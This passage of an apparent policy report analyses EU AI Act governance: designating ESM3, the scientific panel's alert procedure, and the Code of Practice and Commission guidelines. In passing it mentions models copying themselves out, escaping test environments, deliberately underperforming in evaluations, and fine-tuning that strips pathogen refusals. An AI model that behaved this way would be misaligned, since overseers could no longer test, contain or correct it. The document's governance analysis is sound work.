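*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed public argument for a designation. It argues that the upper tier's duties should apply to ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A user enters whatever is known about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins that don't exist in nature and to screen thousands of variants by computer before making any in a laboratory.

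The models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while EvolutionaryScale offers the other two only through an online service with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Modest help at several steps can matter because an attacker has to succeed at all seven. Suppose, for illustration, that the steps are independent and an attacker has a 50% chance at each. The overall chance of success is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a tool raised the chance at four steps to 70%, the overall chance would be 0.7^4 × 0.5^3, or about 3%, nearly four times as high.

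But this only shows that help at several steps multiplies, and the size of that help is disputed. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and they call the ratings subjective. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to raise the real-world risk. A Commission official who wanted to designate ESM3 would need better evidence, ideally from biologists who had tested what the model adds to older tools.

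#### Is it a general-purpose model?

The larger obstacle is legal, because the Commission can only designate a GPAI model, so a narrow model stays outside the tier however dangerous it is. Companies can clearly build ESM3 into many products, but a GPAI model must also display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Whether ESM3 does so depends on whether designing proteins, predicting their shape and working out their function are distinct tasks or variations on one task.

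There are reasonable arguments for including ESM3. Under one of the Act's recitals, models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output, which would be odd if no GPAI model could handle them. The European Commission also accepted in an earlier Q&A that a model can be general within a single modality "if the modality is flexible enough".

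However, the examples it gave there were text, audio, images and video, and the reference to biological sequences could just as well concern a chatbot that can also read genetic code. The language test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines is even less favourable. The Commission said it chose this test because no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Qureshi and colleagues note that the guidelines list models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that aren't general-purpose, and that ESM3 looks a lot like them. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still include ESM3, but it would have to explain why it was departing from its published reasoning, which EvolutionaryScale would quote in court.

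#### The compute figure

There is also a problem with the numbers. Qureshi and colleagues attribute training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest model, which would put it ten times above the guidelines' marker of 10^23 for a GPAI model. They say that it trained on 771 billion tokens. The standard approximation then gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

about a fifteenth of the marker. The published figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter model, which would reach it by going through the same tokens a little more than twice.

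This weakens the case for designating the model of most concern. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the small model because a malicious user can copy it and run it without any filter, but that model falls below the Commission's compute marker and fails its language test. The large model exceeds the compute marker, but EvolutionaryScale already restricts access to it, a typical measure that a designation would be meant to produce.

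#### What follows for the choice of model

Qureshi and colleagues accept that the Act doesn't currently cover ESM3 in any meaningful way. They see designation as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably alongside revised guidelines that cover models that are general within one specialised field. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model without first classifying it as general-purpose, or adding biological models to the EU's export-control list for goods with both civilian and military uses.

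ESM3 is a useful example of a gap in the guidelines, but it would be a poor first designation because the Commission would have to show that the model is general-purpose before it could address risk. A small language model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that performs close to the frontier on biological or cyber tests would be much easier to designate. Its generality would be obvious, and anyone with access could repeat the tests. The most promising candidates are distilled models and efficient reasoning models, especially if the developer plans to release the weights.

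### Does a file have to prove risk as well as capability?

Lawyers disagree about whether high capability is enough to put a model in the upper tier. On a literal reading of Article 51, it is, because a model needs to meet only "any" of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, and the second is that the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) rejects this reading. It argues that a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Under that definition, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or through its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread through products built on the model.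 Otherwise, the paper argues, a leading model with nearly perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk merely for being advanced.

Article 52 partly supports each side. It lets a provider argue that its highly capable model poses no systemic risk, which implies that high capability and systemic risk are different things. But the provider has to make that argument, and the model stays in the tier until the argument succeeds. So for models above the threshold, the law seems to presume systemic risk and let the provider disprove it.

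It is less clear what the Commission must show to designate a model. None of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concerns whether the model could cause harm, which suggests that the Commission can designate a model on capability or reach alone. But it designates the model "as presenting systemic risks", and a court could well expect it to show that those risks exist. The question will stay open until a provider sues, so advocates should assume the stricter reading and provide evidence of both capability and risk.

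The word "specific" in the definition affects what that evidence should look like. Hacker and colleagues discuss three interpretations:

- The type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or weapons.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
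- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. This would include widespread discrimination and false information.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second interpretation best fits the Act and the Commission's guidelines. If they are right, testers have to show that a model helps a novice with a dangerous task considerably more than an older or weaker model does, which means running the same task with both. The comparison is easy to leave out, and a provider's lawyers would look for it first.

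The comparison can also go out of date. In its 2024 questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission accepted that the models in the tier may change as the frontier advances and society adapts. A provider could wait six months, point to several stronger models and ask the Commission to lift the designation. Hacker and colleagues object that the risk from the older model may not have changed. Advocates who want a designation to last would need to repeat their tests and show that the danger remains.

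### How a qualified alert works

Outsiders can send a file straight to the AI Office, but the scientific panel can give it formal standing. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert without proof, as long as it has "reason to suspect" either that a GPAI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for the upper tier.

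The scientific panel can issue an alert about a concrete risk from any GPAI model, including those already in the upper tier. Designating a flagship model from OpenAI or Google would usually add nothing, because the compute presumption covers it, but an alert about its risks could still prompt the Commission to investigate. The panel can also issue an alert that a model belongs in the upper tier, which is useful for smaller models that the presumption does not cover.

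Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model after the panel alerts it to a concrete risk. It doesn't mention alerts that a model meets the conditions for the tier, even though those alerts seem intended to lead to designation. The omission shouldn't matter much, because the Commission can always designate on its own initiative, but a cautious panel would invoke both grounds when the evidence allows.

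Every alert must identify a contact point for the provider and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. A good file from outside the panel would include the same elements, so that members could check and adapt it instead of starting from nothing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the procedure for the scientific panel's alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. Sending it requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its investigative powers. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies that information. The Office must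 inform the AI Board before it takes any measure.

The AI Office can also close the alert and do nothing. Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and it prevails over *Recital 163*, which says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The implementing regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel information, but not when it closes an alert. Alerts are not named among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish, so the Office could close one without the public hearing of it. But ignoring a formal warning from a majority of experts whom the Commission chose would be risky, especially if the model later caused harm.

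#### Asking for a company's data

The panel may need information that only the provider has, such as internal test results. A rapporteur, the member who leads a task, can ask the Commission to demand it if at least one third of the panel's 60 members agree. The rapporteur has to show that the panel can't do the task without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide once the request is complete. If it approves the request, only the rapporteur and the two members assisting with the task may see the material, for a limited time and through a secure channel.

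The AI Office has more control over alerts than the voting rules suggest. Members can begin an alert by themselves, but only a rapporteur can submit a request for information, and the Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the panel's chair. The regulation doesn't make clear whether the Commission has to appoint one for an alert that members started. Under the regulation, experts are also paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members would have to write such an alert unpaid, on top of their regular jobs. Evidence from outsiders is therefore more useful to the panel, since it may be the only detailed evidence that members can get without the AI Office's help.

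### Who is on the panel

The panel has 60 members, the most the regulation allows, and the Commission can renew their two-year terms. Each EU country and each non-EU country in the European Economic Area should have between one and three nationals on the panel if suitable candidates apply. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four fifths of the panel. According to the Commission's membership list, 11 members come from elsewhere, including Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Most members work in academia, and the rest in public-sector bodies, independent research organisations or civil society.

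The panel is about as receptive as safety advocates could have hoped. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, have both worked on AI risk for years. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher who helped develop the model of attack steps that Qureshi and colleagues applied to ESM3. But the panel also includes lawyers, social scientists and machine-learning researchers with other priorities. An alert needs 31 votes, so advocates have to write files that persuade members who don't already worry about catastrophic risk.

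Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of AI providers. During their term, they can't work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interests, including those of close family, that someone could reasonably see as compromising, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. The AI Office can dismiss members who break these rules.

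The ban covers a member's own contracts but doesn't expressly cover their employer's. This matters because some research organisations test models for the companies that make them. Such a link would belong in the member's declaration and could keep them off a particular task. Advocates preparing a file should read the declarations before deciding whom to approach, because a provider that wants to discredit an alert will read them too.

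### How outsiders can put evidence before it

Outsiders have no right to demand an alert. Only companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can use the formal complaints channel, according to the European Commission's complaints page. But the panel may use information it has gathered itself, and nothing in the implementing regulation stops members from reading research that someone sends them. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that members may not take instructions from anyone. They also can't tell outsiders what they have learned in confidence. An advocate can therefore submit evidence and ask the panel to consider it, but shouldn't expect to hear what happens next.

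A thematic hearing with stakeholders is a more public route. The chair may ask the secretariat to organise one if at least three members want it, and the secretariat must publish the participants and conclusions. Three interested members are far easier to find than 31. A hearing on small models with dangerous capabilities, for example, could put several groups' test results on the record before anyone proposed an alert.

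Safety advocates can exert influence indirectly through the Advisory Forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for non-commercial interests in November 2026, and that the panel's chair and vice-chair took part in the same meeting. Groups with technical expertise can also contribute to the AI Office's own work. For example, the Office sought experts for a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*). Before that, 15 external experts spent about nine months writing studies for the Joint Research Centre on how to classify models, including the studies on compute and reach.

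The safest evidence for a file comes from tests run through a model's public interface or on open weights, because the panel can repeat them and the provider can't easily claim that someone stole its secrets. A public submission should never include instructions for making a pathogen. A group could publish its methods and overall results and offer the sensitive details to the AI Office through a secure channel.

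### No known alert or designation so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission's public pages show no qualified alerts or designations, and the Commission does not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires. An unpublished alert could exist, but a designation would be hard to hide once the list is published. The panel has been in place for only six months, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of whether officials would accept a good one.

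The panel has already had some influence without using its formal powers. On 9 October, it held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI systems that improve themselves. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, the Office invited members to propose topics for future work, and they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The panel could take up a file that fits one of these areas in its ordinary work long before 31 members were ready to vote for an alert.

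This informal cooperation may also make designations rare. The AI Office regards "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If officials received strong evidence about a model below the threshold, they would probably contact the provider first and suggest that it notify the Commission itself. If the provider agreed, advocates would get the result they wanted without a decision that could be challenged in court, but other companies would have no public reasoning to learn from.

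The strongest objection to this work is that models are replaced too quickly. Testing a model thoroughly can take a small team several months, and the panel and the Commission then need more time. By then, the provider may have released a successor, which the old model's designation doesn't automatically cover. The objection has less force for open-weight models, because people keep using and modifying them for years, although designation comes too late to control the copies already in circulation. It is also weaker if the team builds tests that it can rerun on each new release, because later files would then take much less work than the first.

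Getting the missing list published is a simpler goal. The Commission has a duty to publish it, and advocates can ask for it with little effort by letter, through the Advisory Forum or with a request under the EU's rules on access to documents. Once it is published, they can compare it with the models on the market and choose a candidate that is clearly absent, rather than risk spending months on a model that its provider has already notified.

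## The case for working on the Code of Practice and Commission guidelines

The companies that worry safety advocates most will probably stay in the upper tier wherever the Commission sets the compute threshold, so for these companies the content of the duties matters more than who is covered. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. The Code of Practice explains this in about 40 pages. The Commission's guidelines add rules on who counts as a provider and which models the duties cover.

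These texts can also change without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The AI Office can propose an update to the Code, and the Commission can rewrite its guidelines on its own. The AI Office can also make the Code stricter or looser in practice, without changing its text, by telling companies how it interprets a particular measure. An advocate who supplies a good interpretation at the right time could therefore affect nearly every leading Western developer. But signing the Code is voluntary, and the standing forum for discussing it consists of the AI Office and the companies that signed.

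### What a provider has to do

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last covers the upper tier's duties, and it contains ten commitments. These address cases such as a provider preparing to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The provider then reassesses the Framework every year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests it no longer works.

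Every provider must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

For each of the four risks, the provider defines tiers according to what a model can do. For biological risk, a model might be in tier 1 if it explains published science well, in tier 2 if it helps a novice produce a known pathogen, and in tier 3 if it helps an expert design a more dangerous one. The provider must make the tiers measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

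The provider then evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario could, and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a "safe reference model" or the provider searched early for an evaluator and found nobody suitable.

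A weakness of the first exception is that a model on the market before the Code came out can serve as the safe reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters little for flagship models, which are now far more capable than anything from mid-2025, but it could exempt some smaller models from outside testing.

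Under the Code, the provider may develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for flawed tests and failing safeguards. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withhold it as necessary. The Code doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The provider sets that limit and has to justify it to the AI Office, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models without either breaching the Code.

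The security requirements are more specific. A provider must protect a model's weights from insiders and from a non-state group of roughly ten skilled professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also plan for "other expected threat actors", which for a frontier developer should include foreign intelligence services. A model is exempt if a more capable model's weights are openly available, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

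The provider must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases the model. In the report, the provider explains why the risks are acceptable and includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a provider acts in good faith and sends a shorter interim version without delay, the AI Office can let it submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

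After release, the provider has to report serious incidents that its model caused or probably caused. The deadline runs from when the provider learns that the model was involved.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
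| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category covers more than the Act's definition of a serious incident, which prevails if the two conflict. A provider could therefore still dispute whether it had to report an escape that harmed nobody.

### How wording sets the strength of a duty

A less noticed part of the Framework is a forecast. For each risk with tiers, the provider must give "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. If the provider's best model is in tier 1 for biology, it has to estimate when it will have one in tier 2. Regulators and the provider's own security team could use that date to prepare.

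The verb "have" makes the duty stronger than it looks. A provider has a model once training ends, which may be months before release, so the forecast should cover models that the company only uses internally. If Samwald and colleagues had written "release" instead, a company could have waited until it had a launch date to make the forecast.

Other wording weakens the duty. The estimate may be a range, and the Code doesn't limit how wide it can be. "Between three months and five years" would arguably comply, although it is too wide to plan around. The provider must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties, but the measure doesn't require the provider to compare earlier forecasts with what happened.

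Providers also have a reason to give vague forecasts. Under a separate measure, they must act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable. A forecast of reaching tier 2 within two months could be used as evidence that the provider should already have strengthened its safeguards, while a five-year range could not.

| Wording | Weak forecast that it seems to allow | Stricter reading that the AI Office could recommend |
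|---|---|---|
| "reasonably foresee" | No date, because progress is too uncertain | A date based on the trend in the provider's own test scores |
| "time ranges or probability distributions" | Three months to five years | A probability for each of the next four half-years |
| "supported by justifications" | A paragraph on how hard forecasting is | The underlying data and a record of past forecasts |

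The AI Office could probably recommend all three readings without amending the Code. Signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. The AI Office couldn't use guidance to forbid ranges, because the text permits them, but it could explain when a range is too wide to be useful.

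### From the first draft to the final text

The Commission had 13 independent experts write the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May 2025 but arrived in July, three weeks before the duties began to apply, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

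Advocates gained some provisions and lost others between the first draft and the final text.

| Subject | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every provider must consider | Six | Four |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, as appropriate | Required, with two exceptions |
| Protection of outside testers | Suggested as an option | A commitment not to retaliate, under certain conditions |
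| Report to the AI Office | Before the release decision | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |

The list of risks shows how a provision can disappear in stages. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research as separate systemic risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, kept discrimination but moved automated research under loss of human oversight. In the final text, discrimination is only an example for providers to draw on when they look for further risks. Automated research remains part of loss of control, which now includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI models.

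When a risk leaves the list, providers no longer have to treat it as systemic for every model, and those that still do can judge it by something other than measurable tiers. This weakens protection more for discrimination than for automated research, because providers still have to cover automated research when they assess loss of control.

The rules on outside testing, by contrast, became more specific. The first draft left open who would qualify as an evaluator and whether researchers needed legal protection. Under the final text, an evaluator must be financially independent of the provider and have expertise in the risk. After release, the provider gives an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Models that count as similarly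 safe are again exempt.

The change in the report's timing favours companies. Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received the report before the company decided to release the model, so it could have raised concerns while the company could still easily change its plans. Now the Office may not see most of the evidence until millions of people are using the model.

It is hard to establish who pressed for each change. The working group chairs called the second draft a compromise between feedback from providers, civil society and others, and explained their revisions without crediting particular groups. Providers benefit from a later report and shorter publications, and independent researchers from protection against retaliation, but benefiting from a change doesn't prove that a group brought it about. Companies did have an extra channel in the last round, for which the *Third Draft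 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed workshops for providers alongside the survey open to other participants.

In the drafts, the qualifications of outside evaluators and the protection of researchers both began as open questions on which the drafters invited answers. Advocates probably have a better chance of influencing the text by proposing usable wording for such questions than by objecting to provisions the drafters consider finished.

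### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

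An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight of them are no longer on it and one company has joined, but none of the eight was a large developer. The shorter list is therefore weak evidence that support for the Code has fallen.

The gaps in the signatory list are more important. Of the 12 developers that Epoch AI lists with models above 10^25 FLOP, five have accepted the safety chapter: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. The other seven (Meta, Nvidia, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco and Inflection) are not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Some of these companies may not offer an upper-tier model in the EU. But several release open weights, and a bad release decision is hardest to undo when the weights are open.

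The Code also affects companies that haven't signed it. The European Commission expects them to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that when the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it expected providers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. A stricter Code would probably raise expectations for non-signatories such as Meta, although Meta could defend a different approach more easily than a signatory could.

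### The review and what happens if companies reject an update

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years. Since the Code dates from July 2025, the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may propose updates earlier in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the rules, and may design a faster procedure for such updates.

The European Commission will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it. They can decline, and they can leave the Code at any time. It is unclear whether a company that rejected an update could keep relying on the old version. The Commission and the AI Board assessed the 2025 text as adequate and would presumably have to assess the new one too. If they then stopped accepting the old text, the company, like Meta, would have to justify its own measures.

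That would be inconvenient for one company, but if five large developers refused together, it would embarrass the AI Office. The Office relies on the Code to keep its work manageable, since it can check signatories against a common text. It is therefore likely to propose changes that most leading companies will accept. Advocates who want a fixed limit on acceptable risk, for example, can expect the companies to resist it and the AI Office to hesitate.

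The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to respond by giving a code general validity. Even that power might not have forced Meta to follow the Code, because the Act still allowed providers to comply by other means. The Commission can still impose common rules if the Code proves inadequate. But the AI Office assessed the Code positively in 2025, so it would need a good reason to reverse itself, such as a risk that the Code fails to address or an update that the companies had blocked.

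The power to impose common rules may still be useful as a threat. Companies have more reason to accept a moderate update if they think the alternative is binding rules they can't withdraw from. But the threat works only if companies believe enough governments would vote for strict rules, and France and Germany have been asking for lighter ones.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories and officials now work out how to apply the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Civil society groups, academics and non-signatory companies have no seat, although more than 1,000 stakeholders could comment during the drafting stage.

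There is a reasonable case for keeping the meetings small. Companies are more likely to describe problems with their safeguards if journalists and competitors that haven't signed the Code aren't listening. Regular contact also lets the AI Office correct a company's misreading before it leads to a breach. The danger is that officials will repeatedly hear why a measure is impractical without hearing why it matters.

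At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to learn about risks by analysing how people use a model after release, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Participants also discussed copyright rules for web crawlers and "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks.

A marginal-risk clause lets a company relax its own rules if a competitor has already released something dangerous. Suppose two companies both consider it unacceptable to release a model that can help with known pathogens unless it has strong safeguards. If one releases such a model with weak safeguards, the other could argue that its own release would add little danger, since attackers can already use the first model. A third company could then point to both, and the limit would disappear even though each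 decision might look defensible alone.

The Code doesn't mention these clauses. It allows a provider to proceed only if the risks from its own model are acceptable, which on a strict reading makes a competitor's conduct irrelevant. But the provider defines what is acceptable, so it can try to write the exception into that definition. The AI Office told the meeting that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The AI Office thus set limits that the Code doesn't state, but it also accepted that the clauses have a place under the Code.

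This may be advocates' best current opportunity, because the AI Office has taken a position without publicly defining its terms. Advocates could propose that a company must notify the Office before it relies on the clause, show that the competitor's model gives attackers the same help, and keep its own safeguards in place unless it can show that they make no difference. They could send officials a short memo before the next meeting, and no legislator would have to approve the result.

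### Interpreting the Code one commitment at a time

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a useful model for this kind of work. It covers only Commitment 8, under which a provider must decide who is responsible for managing systemic risks, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

The Code distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks that arise from research and products, supporting and monitoring the management of those risks, and assuring the board that it is adequate. In one arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development.

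To clarify these duties, the European Commission's report examines the wording of Commitment 8, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules. It also compares the duties with practice in other safety-critical industries, then sets out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. The report isn't binding, but officials can use its interpretation when they examine a company's Framework.

Advocates could write similar reports on forecasts, safety margins or outside testing. They would need a lawyer and someone who understands how frontier companies evaluate models, and the work would take perhaps two or three months. The AI Office could ignore the result, but its evaluation unit is small, and a draft on a question its staff have to settle anyway would save them time.

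### What the guidelines do

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain which models count as general-purpose, who their provider is, when a model reaches the market, when open-source exemptions apply and which compute counts towards the threshold. Because the guidelines set out the Commission's view of whom the Act covers, they also matter to providers that have not signed the Code, which is an agreement about how to meet the Act's duties.

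The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they shape practice until the courts rule, as the lawyer Nils Rauer pointed out in Out-Law News' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. They also restrict the Commission, because under the Court's case law an EU institution that publishes rules for its own conduct can't depart from them in a single case without giving good reasons. Safety advocates therefore have reason to seek favourable wording and to oppose wording that can stop officials from acting against a model that worries them.

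The Act sets no fixed date for revising guidelines. Member states or the AI Office can request an update, and the Commission can start one itself. In 2025, the Commission published a working document, invited comments through a survey until 22 May, and adopted the guidelines in July. The text changed considerably after this short consultation. In the working document, a model that could generate text or images counted as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised this to 10^23.

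### The one-third rule

The Commission also changed the rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Thousands of businesses fine-tune existing models, and the Commission didn't want all of them to become providers with legal duties. Under the final guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

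For the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, which took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit for a modification is

(2.4 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A company that trained the model on another 50 billion tokens would use

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^10) = 6 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is less than a hundredth of the limit. It would have to train on about 6.7 trillion tokens before it became the provider of a model with systemic risk.

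If a company can't know or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the guidelines use the relevant threshold instead. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an upper-tier model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other GPAI models.

Out-Law News reported that the working document used a fixed limit for every upper-tier model. The final version is much more lenient for modifications of the largest models.

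| Compute used for the original | Limit in the working document | Limit in the final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

In the last row, which matches the estimate for Grok 4, the final limit is 50 times as high. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to modify such a model, ten times the Act's threshold for a whole upper-tier model, without becoming its provider under the rule. The rule is also odd for models of that size, because a company that doesn't know the original's compute faces the fallback limit, which is lower than the limit for a company that does.

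Few companies other than the leading developers could afford modifications on that scale, and the AI Office thought in 2025 that no existing modification reached even the lower limit. More seriously, dangerous modifications can take little compute. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to stop refusing questions about pathogens can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A company that published the result would normally stay far below the limit, even though it had removed the safeguards that the original provider's risk assessment relied on.

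The guidelines offer a way to deal with this because they treat the one-third figure only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Advocates could ask the Commission to add a second indicator for companies that publish an upper-tier model after deliberately removing its safeguards. They should keep it narrow, because a rule that covered every fine-tuned model would put hobbyists and small firms under duties they couldn't meet, and the AI Office couldn't supervise them.

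Some would prefer to hold the original provider responsible, since it has the most knowledge and money. The Code already requires safeguards robust enough for the way a company releases its model, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they should withstand. But no known safeguard reliably survives when an attacker has the weights, and a company that hasn't signed the Code may never have promised to try. The two approaches work better together, since holding the provider responsible affects its decision to release the weights and the other approach affects what businesses do with them afterwards.

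### The questions and answers of 2026

In 2026, the AI Office also published a less formal explanation of the rules, a Q&A on GPAI duties based on questions from webinars and consultations. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it covers systemic-risk classification, open-source models and serious-incident reporting. It also explains how duties can shift when another company modifies a model, depending on the extent of the change and who controls the resulting system.

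The AI Office's answers to submitted questions have less legal weight than the guidelines, but they are easier to change and compliance staff probably read them first. They suit small clarifications, such as whether a provider should report a model that escaped from a test environment. Submitting a question takes an advocacy group almost no effort. If the AI Office answers it, companies will find it harder to claim that they didn't know what officials expected.

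The Commission doesn't appear to have revised the Code or the guidelines by early December 2026. Officials have so far preferred to explain the existing texts, and a small group can contribute most quickly to that work.

### Is the text really the problem?

A sceptic could reply that the Code is already demanding enough and that advocates should make companies follow it before trying to improve it. This is a strong objection. A company that honestly tested its models, set sensible risk tiers and held back any model that exceeded them would satisfy most safety researchers. Better wording would do little to stop a company from writing a careful report to justify a decision it had already made.

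The AI Office can only enforce a duty if it is clear what would breach it. If a company forecasts that it will reach its next risk tier "some time in the next five years", officials need a published interpretation of the forecasting measure before they can confidently call the forecast inadequate. Work on interpretation therefore helps enforcement most where the current text lets a company meet the wording of a measure without achieving its purpose.

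Progress here is also easy to lose. A later Commission could withdraw a helpful guideline, and if it ever requests a harmonised standard for the upper tier, companies will have a text that offers them stronger legal protection than the Code. Either could happen within a few years, so it makes more sense to spend weeks on marginal-risk clauses and forecasts now than two years on an ideal new Code. The exception is the review due by July 2027. Groups that want earlier reports to the AI Office, or a longer list of compulsory risks, should have draft wording ready by the spring of that year, before officials and companies agree on what the update will cover.

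## The case for working on harmonised standards

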